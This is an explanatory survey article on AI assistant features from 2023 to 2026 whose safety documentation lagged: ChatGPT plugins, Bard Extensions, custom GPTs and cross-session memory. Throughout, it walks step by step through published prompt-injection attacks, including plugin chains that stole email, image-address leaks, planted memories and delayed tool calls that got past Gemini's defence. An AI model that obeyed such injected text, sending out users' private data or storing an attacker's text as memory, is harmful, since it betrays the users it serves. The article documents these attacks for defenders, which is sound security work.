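# Assistant features that widened access or action without safety documentation, 2023 to 2026

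## What the features do, what counts as safety documentation, and how prompt injection works

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot began as chat windows where a person typed a question and a language model wrote an answer. Since 2023 their developers have added functions that let an assistant keep notes about its user between conversations, search a mailbox, open files in cloud storage, call programs written by other companies, and start work at a scheduled time without the user present. Each of these functions is an assistant feature, whether or not it comes with a new model. Developers announced many of them in a product post, a release note or a tweet.

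Critics have said that assistant features outran their safety work almost since the features first appeared. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) looked at Bing Chat, the first ChatGPT plugins and Microsoft's copilots and wrote that the race to integrate models into other software was "not accompanied by adequate guardrails and safety evaluations". Whether that criticism was fair, and whether it stayed fair, depends on the feature. Judging it requires knowing what the feature lets the product do, how an attacker can exploit that, and what a developer would have to publish to count as having documented the risk.

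### A model and the product around it

A large language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are small units of text, and produces another sequence. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls the input sequence the model's context. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the model can "see" only what fits into this context while it writes. A model therefore has no standing access to anyone's mail. That access comes from the product, the software that the developer builds around the model. In ChatGPT, this software includes a fixed system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), safety filters, and tools for remembering past chats.

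A tool is a function that the product can run, such as a calendar search. The product puts a structured description of each tool into the model's context, with its name, its parameters and what it does. When the model outputs a request in the matching format, known as a tool call, the surrounding software carries it out. To send an email, for example, the model writes the tool call as text and the software sends the message.

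Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* describes two steps for linking an assistant to an outside service. The user connects the account, then allows the assistant to use particular tools on it. For a calendar, these might be "retrieve events", "create event" and "edit event". The first only reads data, while the other two are write actions, which create, change, send or delete something. The charity also worries about consent fatigue, in which people who tire of permission screens tick the box that always grants access.

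When a user asks an assistant to "summarise my unread mail", the product assembles a context from the system prompt, the tool descriptions, any stored notes about the user, and the request itself. The model responds with a tool call for the unread messages. The product checks that the user has allowed this, fetches the messages with the user's own access rights, adds their full text to the context and runs the model again. The model writes a summary, and the product displays it, perhaps with links and images. The user sees one question and one answer, but the model has also processed text from everyone who happened to write to that address.

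### Indirect prompt injection

Suppose an attacker sent one of the unread messages and hid instructions for the assistant in it, perhaps in white type on a white background, so the user never sees them. The product combines the user's request with the text of all the unread messages, so the hidden instructions reach the model as ordinary tokens. If the model treats them as part of its task, it may output tool calls that the user never wanted, such as one that searches the mailbox for something private and another that passes the result on. The product runs these calls because they are well-formed and made under the user's permissions.

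This is indirect prompt injection, a name that Greshake and colleagues introduced. It is indirect because the attacker leaves text where the assistant will later read it, rather than prompting the assistant directly. They showed it working on live systems. For example, hidden text on a web page could steer the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser when a user had the page open. They also foresaw attacks on personal assistants that can read and send email and access personal data. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the fault as an "authority mismatch", in which outside content influences the assistant's behaviour although its source has no right to direct it.

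Prompt injection is usually compared with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the form's contents as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database handles data and instructions differently, while a model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so it can't simply ignore injected instructions. In his example, a candidate hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve him. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted go-between that an outsider can trick into misusing its powers, and doubts that anyone will ever fully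 remove the weakness.

Developers try to help models distinguish trusted instructions from outside text. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes training models to rank trusted instructions above untrusted ones. Microsoft (2025) uses a technique called Spotlighting, which marks outside text by surrounding it with random delimiters, inserting a marker throughout it or encoding it. The system prompt then instructs the model not to obey text marked this way. These methods make attacks less likely to work. Microsoft classes Spotlighting as a probabilistic defence, which may miss some attacks, as opposed to a deterministic defence, which guarantees by design that a particular attack will fail. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering but not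 a hard boundary.

*Position, Role or Label?* (October 2026) suggests how weak the boundary can be. It placed conflicting instructions inside realistic text across 50 scenarios: a developer's prompt of about 200 words, a user request, a file returned by a tool, and a page of saved notes. Models followed the later instruction more than half the time in 25 of 26 configurations of model and reasoning mode. In the mail example, the stranger's message comes last. The models named in the results, gpt-oss and Qwen 3.5, are not the ones behind the main commercial assistants, so I would not assume the same rate for those assistants. But a tendency to follow later instructions is a risk for any product that fetches outside text after the user's request.

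How often attacks succeed depends on the model and on how many tries the attacker gets. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. To succeed, an attack had to trigger a harmful action and leave no trace of it in the final answer, which is usually all the user reads. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By July 2026 the best results had improved. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent found no successful attack in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based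 prompt injection*. Schneier concludes that prevention is impossible in general but that blocking specific cases is getting much better, which seems about right. Even a 2% success rate is useful to an attacker who can write to thousands of inboxes at almost no cost.

A developer who adds a feature can change the risk of prompt injection without changing the model. VentureBeat reported, citing Anthropic's figures, that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

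In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection to any significant degree. By October 2026, the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails that targeted AI assistants as well as human readers, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*.

### How private data gets out

An injected instruction needs a capability to exploit. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) splits an attack into a source, a way to influence the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous if an attacker can use it. For data theft, the sink is an exfiltration route, a way to send private data to the attacker.

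The least visible way to steal data is through images. When a browser loads an image, it sends the full web address to the server that hosts it, and servers commonly log the addresses they receive. An attacker who gets the model to write an image address containing private text therefore collects that text as soon as the user's browser loads the image. This is a zero-click attack, meaning the victim only has to use the product normally. ChatGPT had this weakness for a long time. Willison (2023) noted that OpenAI responded in December 2023 by adding a check on whether each image was safe to display. Blocking all images from outside sites would have been simpler.

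Links work on the same principle, but the user must click unless the product opens or previews the address itself. Approving only well-known sites does not fully prevent leaks, because a well-known site may redirect the visitor elsewhere. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which ChatGPT may fetch an address automatically only if an independent web crawler, with no access to user conversations, has already seen that exact address in public. Otherwise, ChatGPT tries another site or warns the user. OpenAI says the rule addresses leaks through the address itself and does not guarantee that the page's content is trustworthy.

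Tools give attackers more ways to extract data. An assistant that can send email can mail the data out, and one that can write to a public code repository can post it there. Microsoft also describes covert channels, in which an observer learns one bit of information from whether a tool ran.

Prompt injection can do harm without stealing anything. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes a demonstration inside OpenAI in which a planted email led an agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had wanted an out-of-office reply. Limits on web addresses would not prevent this, but requiring a person to approve the message would. Copilot in Outlook works this way, drafting messages that the user then sends.

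The developer Simon Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out in one system. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he writes that vendors who receive a report of a prompt injection attack on such a system usually block the route for sending data out. Untrusted content can still get in, since an inbox accepts mail from strangers.

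### What a developer may publish

The most complete form of safety documentation is the system card, a developer's published report on the safety testing of a model or product. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 covers malicious use of coding agents and resistance to prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing, among other topics. Most cards describe a model, however, and only four of the 30 AI agents in one audit had a card of their own, according to a University of Cambridge account.

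Launch posts announce features and are mainly promotional, though some contain real evidence. When Anthropic widened the release of its Claude extension for Chrome, its post compared how the new version and the original configuration performed against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts per environment. Release notes are short, dated notices of what changed and seldom have room for more. Help pages explain how to use a feature and often contain the frankest warnings. Privacy International quotes one for Claude that acknowledges outsiders could trick the assistant into sending them information and advises users to monitor it and stop it if it behaves unexpectedly.

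In-product warnings appear when users are deciding whether to use a feature. OpenAI says that when a user connects ChatGPT to another app, it explains what data the assistant may access and what could go wrong. Trust centres give business customers security certificates, audit reports and data-handling policies. A certificate can show that a company controls access to its servers without showing how often prompt injection through a planted email succeeds.

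### A four-part test

A claim that a feature shipped without safety documentation needs a standard that works for a memory setting as well as for a browser agent. By launch day, was there a public document that:

1. names the feature, and not just the model underneath;
2. describes the risks the feature brings;
3. reports testing, with some account of what the developer tried and found;
4. says what risk remains?

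A release can meet some of the requirements for safety documentation and miss others. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the company had done "extensive red-teaming" (attacking its own product to find weaknesses) and that prompt injection remained an unsolved problem. Willison welcomed the admission. The passage he quoted meets the requirements to describe the risk and what remains unsolved, but not the requirement on testing, because it gives no results. Partial documentation like this is common enough that a plain yes or no would mislead.

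The launch date can also be hard to determine. Anthropic's comparison for the Chrome extension came with a later release, after some users already had the product through a research preview, so anyone who treats the preview as the launch has to look for an earlier document.

The test measures only disclosure, so a missing document does not show that a developer skipped testing. OpenAI says its teams have spent thousands of hours on prompt injection alone, and most of that work would leave no public record tied to a single feature. A full document does not make a feature safe either; the Opus 4.6 figures, for example, came from a system card.

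Developers also edit old pages, which makes it harder to establish what they said at launch. OpenAI's November 2025 post on prompt injection has an undated counterpart, *Understanding prompt injections*, which is shorter and omits the remark that attackers had not yet widely adopted the technique. A reader who finds only the later page learns little about what OpenAI was telling users in November 2025. Some developers record their edits. Anthropic's (2025) system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a dated list of changes that includes corrected typing errors and, in December 2025, a new paragraph. Without such a list or an archived copy, the wording on launch day is unknown, and the entry for that feature should be "not established" rather than "absent".

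## 2023 to 2024: ChatGPT plugins, Bard extensions and custom GPTs

OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins, the first feature examined here, on 23 March 2023. Plugins connected the chatbot to other companies' services, so users could search for flights through Expedia, shop through Instacart, or let ChatGPT read their email through Zapier, which links applications together. Within a year OpenAI had begun to replace plugins with custom GPTs, and Google had given its chatbot, Bard, access to users' mail and documents.

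### How a plugin worked

To offer a plugin, a developer wrote two files. One file, the manifest, gave the plugin's name, its login method and a description of what it did. OpenAI's launch post, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), included a sample manifest for a to-do list manager, with one description for people and another for the model. The other file described the plugin's API (application programming interface), the requests its server would accept from other programs.

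*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) reproduced simplified versions of the manifest and API file for the plugin from Kayak, a travel search company. The manifest described the plugin as a way to search for flights, places to stay and rental cars. The API file listed a flight search with a field for the departure point, which Kayak would estimate if the model left it blank.

Users installed plugins from a store inside ChatGPT and switched on the ones they wanted for a conversation, up to three at a time according to MIT Sloan. ChatGPT then added the description written for the model and the list of API requests to the model's context. OpenAI's documentation, which a developer quoted in the forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, called the message containing them "invisible to end users".

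A plugin call worked like any other tool call, and the developer's server carried out the request. The data ChatGPT sent could include details the user hadn't typed, such as their country and state.

The model decided when to run a plugin based on the text in its context, which included developers' own descriptions of their plugins and whatever the plugins returned, such as the contents of a web page. All the plugins in a conversation shared that context, so text from one could lead the model to call another.

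### What OpenAI disclosed at launch

In a section of the post headed "Safety and broader implications", OpenAI wrote that connecting language models to outside tools brought "significant new risks". It said plugins might take harmful or unintended actions and might help people defraud, mislead or abuse others. Before launch, OpenAI staff and outside collaborators had attacked the system and found that plugins released without safeguards could perform sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received.

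OpenAI also explained how it had limited its own plugins. The web browser could only make GET requests, which ask a server for a page, so it could not submit forms. The code interpreter ran the model's Python code in a sealed environment without internet access. OpenAI opened plugins to a small number of developers and paying subscribers before widening access, and gave the red-teaming results as one reason for going slowly.

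Another plugin, which developers could host themselves, let ChatGPT search a collection of private files, notes and emails. OpenAI wrote that the plugin had no external effects and that the main risk was data authorisation and privacy. That is true of the plugin alone, but a user who kept emails from strangers in the collection and also switched on a plugin that fetched web addresses would have had the full lethal trifecta in one conversation.

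Under the four-part test, the post clearly names the feature and describes its risks, but only partly meets the testing requirement. OpenAI disclosed what its testers found, but not what they tried, how many attempts they made or how often they succeeded. The findings concern plugins "released without safeguards", so readers couldn't tell whether the testers tried again with safeguards in place.

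OpenAI wrote very little in the post about remaining risks. It said that limiting its browser to GET requests "reduces (but does not eliminate) certain classes of safety risks", but did not name the risks left over, which include data theft through web addresses.

### From a web page to a mailbox

Outsiders were demonstrating prompt injection through plugins within two months. On 15 May 2023, Willison described the first case he had seen in the wild (*Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, 2023). Someone had added instructions to the end of a video's transcript, and ChatGPT followed them when a user asked it to summarise the video through the VoxScript plugin.

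Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a more serious attack, which he explained in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* on his blog, Embrace The Red. He had noticed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT start a flight search in the Expedia plugin when the user had only asked it to open the page. He then looked for a plugin with access to something more valuable and chose Zapier's, which could read a user's email once they had granted permission.

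In his demonstration, the user asks ChatGPT to visit a page through WebPilot, a browsing plugin made by another company. Instructions on the page lead ChatGPT to fetch the user's latest email through Zapier and summarise it. ChatGPT then uses WebPilot again to open an address on the attacker's server, with the summary included in the address. The user does nothing after the initial request. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called this the first working theft of private data through plugins he had seen.

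Rehberger named the attack cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site without the visitor's knowledge. He later pointed out that, unlike the original, the plugin version also threatened operations that only read data, because ChatGPT had several ways to send the results to an attacker.

According to Iqbal and colleagues, OpenAI required developers to build a confirmation step for requests that might alter a user's data. This requirement did not cover Rehberger's chain, which only read an email and opened a web page.

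Zapier responded quickly by requiring users to confirm actions while logged in to their accounts. Rehberger stressed that the login mattered, because an attacker could otherwise have ChatGPT follow a confirmation link in the chat. The fix protected only Zapier's users. In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Saif asked what OpenAI was doing about the attack and whether there was a middle ground, because approving every request on Zapier's website made the product worse to use.

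Rehberger then examined other plugins that could act for a user. He reported in Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* that 51 of the 445 approved plugins used OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one service access to their account on another without sharing the password. Several of those he sampled were vulnerable to the same attack. One was Chat with Code, which worked with GitHub, where programmers store source code. A malicious web page could use the plugin to make all of a user's private code public.

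By then OpenAI had published a rule against plugins that acted without asking the user, saying it would reject them. Rehberger found that OpenAI did not seem to be enforcing the rule, and wrote that he had contacted the company at least four times with little or no response. OpenAI removed Chat with Code only after a Reddit user described how ChatGPT had posted to GitHub unprompted, apparently by accident, and the story reached the front page of Hacker News. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* adds that other plugins remained vulnerable.

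### What Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner found in the store

Rehberger looked for plugins that an outsider could exploit. Iqbal and colleagues studied more broadly how plugins, users and ChatGPT could attack one another. They drew up a taxonomy of possible attacks, then compared it with the manifests and API files of 268 plugins in the store on 6 June 2023. They installed and used the plugins that looked risky, revising the taxonomy as they went.

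The researchers counted 35 plugins that could harvest user data, 27 that could help someone hijack a user's account on another service, and 6 that could take over the ChatGPT session. ChatSSHPlug, which managed remote servers, asked users to share their passwords or private keys. PDF Exporter turned conversations into documents by sending them to its developer's server, and in the researchers' test the text it sent included login details.

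Other cases depended on the plugins' hidden descriptions. The description of AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product listings, included an instruction to always reply in English. Once it was enabled, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, even when the user wrote in another language and never used the plugin. Expedia's description included an instruction to use its plugin for every travel question. When researchers also enabled two competing travel plugins, ChatGPT used Expedia without asking which plugin the researchers preferred. Both cases show that a developer could influence a conversation through text the user normally wouldn't see, though neither is a theft.

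These counts measure potential for harm. In *LLM Platform Security*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Iqbal (2023) stresses that plugins "could" steal credentials or chat histories and that the researchers did not assess whether any did. Some risky behaviour was also part of the service, since a tool that manages a server needs some access to it. The study is better evidence about OpenAI's controls than about the intentions of plugin developers.

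Iqbal and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI before publishing. OpenAI concluded that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that users and plugins were at risk too. They also learned that at least one plugin developer had reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and that OpenAI had not fixed it.

The researchers suspected that OpenAI had not systematically worked through possible attacks when it designed the plugin system. OpenAI's launch post shows that its testers had already found prompt injection and fraudulent email, but the company could still have chosen a design that allowed such attacks. Iqbal and colleagues recommended running each plugin in its own sealed environment with controlled exchanges between them, and Rehberger wanted plugins to be unable to call one another by default. Either change would have limited how freely plugins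 could work together on one request, such as booking a flight and a hotel. OpenAI encouraged this kind of use, which made plugins more useful but also made Rehberger's attack possible.

### Google's Bard Extensions

Google launched Bard Extensions on 19 September 2023. They let Bard find information in a user's Gmail, Docs and Drive, as well as in Maps, YouTube, and Google's flight and hotel searches, and combine the results in one conversation. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the extensions were opt-in and that Gmail, Docs and Drive were bundled as Google Workspace.

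The launch post, *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* (Pinsky, 2023), deals with risk in a short passage on privacy. Google promised that human reviewers would not see content from the three Workspace services, and that it would not use this content to show advertisements or train Bard. Users could turn the extensions off at any time. These are meaningful promises about Google's own conduct, but they don't address what a stranger might do by emailing the user or sharing a document with them. The post mentions neither prompt injection nor testing.

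Rehberger, working with Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake, reported an attack to Google on the day of the launch, according to the timeline in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*. An attacker could put instructions in a Google Doc and share it with a victim without their consent. When Bard read the document, it leaked part of the victim's conversation through an image address.

As a defence, Google used a browser rule that allowed Bard to load images only from approved addresses, including Google's own. But Google lets anyone run small programs on its domains through a service called Apps Script, and Rehberger used one of these programs to collect the data.

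The demonstration took text from the conversation, not from the user's mailbox. Even so, the extensions had changed the risks of using Bard, because the same context could now contain both private documents and material from strangers. In November, Willison (2023) wrote in *Hacking Google Bard* that attacks of this kind were "inevitable" in any system that combines the two.

Google confirmed on 19 October that it had fixed the problem. Rehberger couldn't tell exactly how. The browser rule was unchanged and images still appeared, so he guessed that Google was now filtering the data out of the addresses. Rehberger listed the image route as fixed in Bard, Bing Chat and Claude as of November 2023, but as "won't fix" in ChatGPT, in his conference slides for Embrace The Red, *37C3 New Important Instructions*. OpenAI introduced its partial check the following month.

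Google may have tested the extensions before launch without saying so. When the security company HiddenLayer later reported prompt injection through the Workspace extension of Gemini, Bard's successor, a Google spokesperson told SC Media that Google consistently ran red-teaming exercises and trained its models to resist such attacks. The spokesperson was answering a reporter's question about the vulnerability and gave no results.

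### Custom GPTs and the end of plugins

OpenAI introduced custom GPTs on 6 November 2023. A GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user can set up with their own instructions and files, without writing code, and share with others. Developers could also give a GPT actions, which are requests to an outside service, similar to those plugins made. OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) suggested connecting GPTs to databases, email inboxes and online shops. Developers could reuse their old plugin manifests to define actions.

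OpenAI's safety text this time was mainly about GPT builders. Builders would not see users' chats, and new systems would help review GPTs for fraud, hateful content and adult themes. Builders could verify their identity, and users could report GPTs that worried them. On outside services, OpenAI promised that users could choose whether a GPT sent data to another company's API. This control was in ChatGPT itself, which was closer to the protection Rehberger had asked for than a rule for each developer to follow.

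The post contains no red-teaming results and doesn't mention prompt injection, although OpenAI had reported both for plugins eight months earlier and wrote that actions drew on what it had learned from plugins. OpenAI did say that moving towards AI agents would need "careful technical and safety work" and promised more analysis soon.

In December 2023, Rehberger showed that someone could build a GPT that tricks users into giving up their login details and sends those details to an outside server, as ZeroSecurity reported. OpenAI later patched a flaw in GPT actions that had exposed part of its cloud infrastructure. BeyondMachines' *SSRF vulnerability in ChatGPT Custom GPTs actions exposes Azure cloud infrastructure* describes the flaw as a classic web vulnerability unrelated to AI.

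OpenAI removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen on the day it announced GPTs, according to Gizmodo. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier that plugins lacked "product market fit". Users could not start new plugin conversations after 19 March 2024, and existing ones ended on 9 April. In the explanation quoted by KnowTechie, OpenAI said that users and builders had taken up GPTs and did not mention security.

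Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* reports that OpenAI said GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins. Withdrawing plugins therefore didn't remove the underlying risk. Actions had a similar structure to plugins, and the later Model Context Protocol also lets a model choose tools based on descriptions in its context. OpenAI has since reused the name "plugins" for packages that can include tools built on that protocol.

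### What the first disclosure achieved

The table applies the four-part test to the three launch posts.

| Launch | Names the feature | Describes the risks | Reports testing | Says what risk remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins, March 2023 | Yes | Yes, including prompt injection and fraudulent email | In part: findings, without methods or rates | Barely: one remark about browsing |
| Bard Extensions, September 2023 | Yes | Only Google's handling of private data | No | No |
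| Custom GPTs, November 2023 | Yes | In part: harmful GPTs and data sent to outside services | No | No |

OpenAI therefore disclosed the most at the first launch, when it offered the feature to the fewest people. The plugin post did not set a minimum standard, because at least one launch later in 2023 disclosed less. Not all later launches did, since Anthropic's figures for its Chrome extension, for example, include the kind of success rates that OpenAI left out in 2023.

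The post also did little to prevent the attacks it described. OpenAI had left much of the protection to plugin developers, who needed to know which attacks ChatGPT would stop and which they had to stop themselves. In May 2023, Rehberger found little or no guidance on this and proposed a "security contract" to divide the responsibilities. The confirmation rule was a first step, but Iqbal and colleagues cited a report that OpenAI had assigned one person to review every published plugin.

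SC Media reported that researchers at Salt Labs had found a flaw in ChatGPT that let an attacker install a malicious plugin on a user's account if the user clicked a link. Several plugins also had login flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaw in ChatGPT. According to TechTarget, Salt Labs also wanted OpenAI's documentation for plugins and GPT actions to be clearer about the security risks of setting up logins incorrectly.

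## 2024 to 2026: memory that lasts across conversations

Until 2024, most of what entered ChatGPT's context during a conversation had no effect on the next one. A malicious web page could hijack a session that used plugins, but a new chat started without that page in its context. On 13 February 2024, OpenAI gave a small group of users a memory feature, and Google and Anthropic later added their own. All three products store text about the user and add it to the context of later conversations.

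### Saved memories and chat history in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) introduced what the company now calls saved memories. The model calls a memory tool to write a short note when the user asks it to remember something, or without being asked. In one of OpenAI's examples, a parent mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish and later gets a birthday card design with a jellyfish in a party hat. Users can read and delete individual notes in their settings, but deleting a chat does not delete the notes that came from it. In September 2024 OpenAI opened the feature to Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users and added an on-screen notice for each new memory.

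On 10 April 2025 OpenAI added chat history, which lets ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. Willison (2025), in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, wrote that the closest thing to an official announcement he could find was a tweet, with a few more details on a help page. OpenAI also put a short update at the top of its 2024 post. Paying subscribers got the feature first, and free users got a lighter version from 3 June.

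Relying on an investigation by Rehberger, Willison concluded that ChatGPT kept a detailed written summary of the user's conversations and inserted it into the context of every new chat. He had assumed that it searched old chats when it needed them. He got ChatGPT to print his own summary, which covered his programming interests, his questions about the energy use of AI, his home town of Half Moon Bay in California and his fondness for pelicans. It also listed his device, the age of his account, and the share of his recent messages that counted as "good interaction quality". He had first noticed the feature when he asked for a picture of a dog in a pelican costume and the result included a Half Moon Bay sign.

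The April change therefore greatly widened what the assistant could read about a person. A saved memory is a single note that the user can see, while the summary drew on everything the user had typed, including things they would never have asked ChatGPT to remember.

### What the developers published

OpenAI's 2024 post has one short paragraph on safety. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that memory raises privacy and safety questions, such as what to remember and how to use it. The company wrote that it was taking steps to assess and reduce biases, and to steer ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asked. The post meets the requirement to name the feature and partly describes its risks. It contains no test results, no statement of remaining risk and no mention of prompt injection, although Rehberger had shown nine months earlier that web pages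 could steer ChatGPT's tools. The updates of April and June 2025 describe the benefits and settings but add nothing on risk.

Google's feature, which stored facts about users of the paid Gemini Advanced plan, is harder to assess because it is not established whether Google reported any safety testing at launch. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the side effects of memory, cites a Gemini release note of 19 November 2024 as its source for the feature.

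Claude could at first recall past conversations only on request, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Brings Automatic Memory to Claude Pro and Max Users* (2025). Anthropic then gave business customers automatic memory, in August 2025 according to MacRumors, or in September according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025). Individual Pro and Max subscribers got it in October.

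Anthropic made the strongest claim about testing. Axios reported that the company had tested memory extensively to confirm that it would not reinforce harmful patterns or make Claude too accommodating. C# Corner's *Anthropic Expands Claude Memory to Pro and Max Users* adds that the tests covered sensitive disclosures, conversations about wellbeing, and attempts to use remembered context to get around safeguards, and that Anthropic adjusted the feature as a result. Later experiments confirmed that these were the right subjects to test. Neither account gives figures, so readers can't tell how often Claude failed before or after the adjustments.

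### One injection, every later conversation

An injected instruction normally lasts only as long as the conversation that contains it. But if it leads the model to call the memory tool, the product saves the attacker's text as one of the user's own notes and feeds it back to the model in later chats, so the attacker has to succeed only once. The saved text also no longer shows where it came from. Developers train models to rank trusted text above outside text, but, as Pulipaka and colleagues describe, current assistants tend to place memories in the system context, among the developer's own instructions. The attacker's text then looks like something the user wanted.

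Rehberger reported to OpenAI in May 2024 that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June he sent the company a complete attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS, which he published that September in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. In this attack, the user opens an untrusted page or document, and hidden text in it causes ChatGPT to save a memory. From then on, ChatGPT sends the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker's server through an invisible image, in new chats as well as the current one.

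OpenAI had partly closed this image route in December 2023, but its check on image addresses ran on the user's device, and only in the web version. The iPhone app remained exposed, and the macOS and Android apps that OpenAI shipped in 2024 had the same vulnerability. The known leak had affected one conversation at a time, but OpenAI's memory feature made it persist across conversations.

In September 2024, OpenAI fixed the macOS app so that images could no longer carry data out, but Rehberger stressed that a web page or document could still write to memory. He advised users to review their stored memories regularly. Planted memories can do harm without any leak, for instance by causing ChatGPT to give false information in later answers. Radware's later *ZombieAgent* attack on ChatGPT used shared files and also relied on memory, storing instructions that ChatGPT carried out before answering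 each new question.

To block this attack, Google generally stops Gemini from calling sensitive tools, including the memory tool, while it processes untrusted content. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, from February 2025, shows how Rehberger got past this defence by delaying the tool call. A user asks Gemini to summarise a document, and hidden text in it tells Gemini to save the attacker's text if a condition is met later in the chat. When the user then gives an ordinary reply that meets the condition, Gemini treats it as a request to save the text.

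Rehberger reported this in December 2024, more than a year after he reported the underlying technique. Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low but left open the possibility of a fix. That rating has some merit, because the victim must upload a malicious document and keep talking, and Gemini shows a notice when it saves a memory. Rehberger accepted that such attacks might be infrequent but argued that the effect on one person could still be significant. He recommended that Gemini ask for confirmation before saving anything.

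By 2026 models had become harder to fool, but they could still be fooled. In Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, Rehberger used ChatGPT to make an image containing a puzzle and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to analyse it. In 5 of 10 attempts, Claude saved false facts about him, including that he worked as an astronaut. Ten attempts are too few to give a reliable rate. The more important finding is that Claude's reasoning flagged a possible injection or questioned whether to store the facts in every attempt, including the five in which it stored them.

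Anthropic had also limited what an attacker could plant in Claude's memory. It instructs Claude never to store commands word for word with the memory tool, and Rehberger found it harder to make instructions persist than false facts. He reported the attack in March 2026. Anthropic closed the ticket as a safety issue and suggested another address, from which he got no reply. Two years earlier, OpenAI had also classified his first memory report as a safety issue.

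### Memory as something to steal

Because of memory, an attacker can also steal private data from a conversation in which the user has opened no private files. Willison (2026) notes that ordinary Claude chat has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, because it holds private data in its memories of past conversations and has a web-fetch tool that both brings in outside text and contacts outside servers.

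Anthropic had limited that tool to exact addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned, so an injected instruction could not make Claude build an address containing private text. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had found that Claude could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul set up a site that offered Claude a long series of links, and Claude's choices spelled out the answer to a question about the user. The site showed this material only to Claude, which made it harder to spot. The server's logs then contained Paul's name, employer and home city.

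According to White Cloud Security, Claude's memory did not include the home city, and Claude inferred it from the name of a hackathon Paul had started at school, which used a nickname for Charlotte. If so, deleting a sensitive fact from memory does not fully protect it, because the model may infer it from something that looks harmless.

Anthropic closed the hole by stopping the tool from following links found in fetched pages. It paid Paul no bounty, saying its own staff had already found the problem, which suggests that Anthropic knew about the leak for at least some of the time it was open. The earlier rule was what Microsoft calls a deterministic defence. It blocked the attacks it covered, but it failed because it still allowed the tool to follow those links.

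The weakness also affected Gemini. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an injection that made Gemini's browsing tool send out a user's saved information and location. Tenable reported it in April 2025, and Google has since blocked that route. *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack* (Underhill, 2025) reports that Rehberger found a way to make Claude's code tool upload chat histories to an attacker's account.

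### Agreement without an attacker

Memory can also change an assistant's answers without any attack. Researchers have mainly studied sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy) and the use of personal facts where they don't belong.

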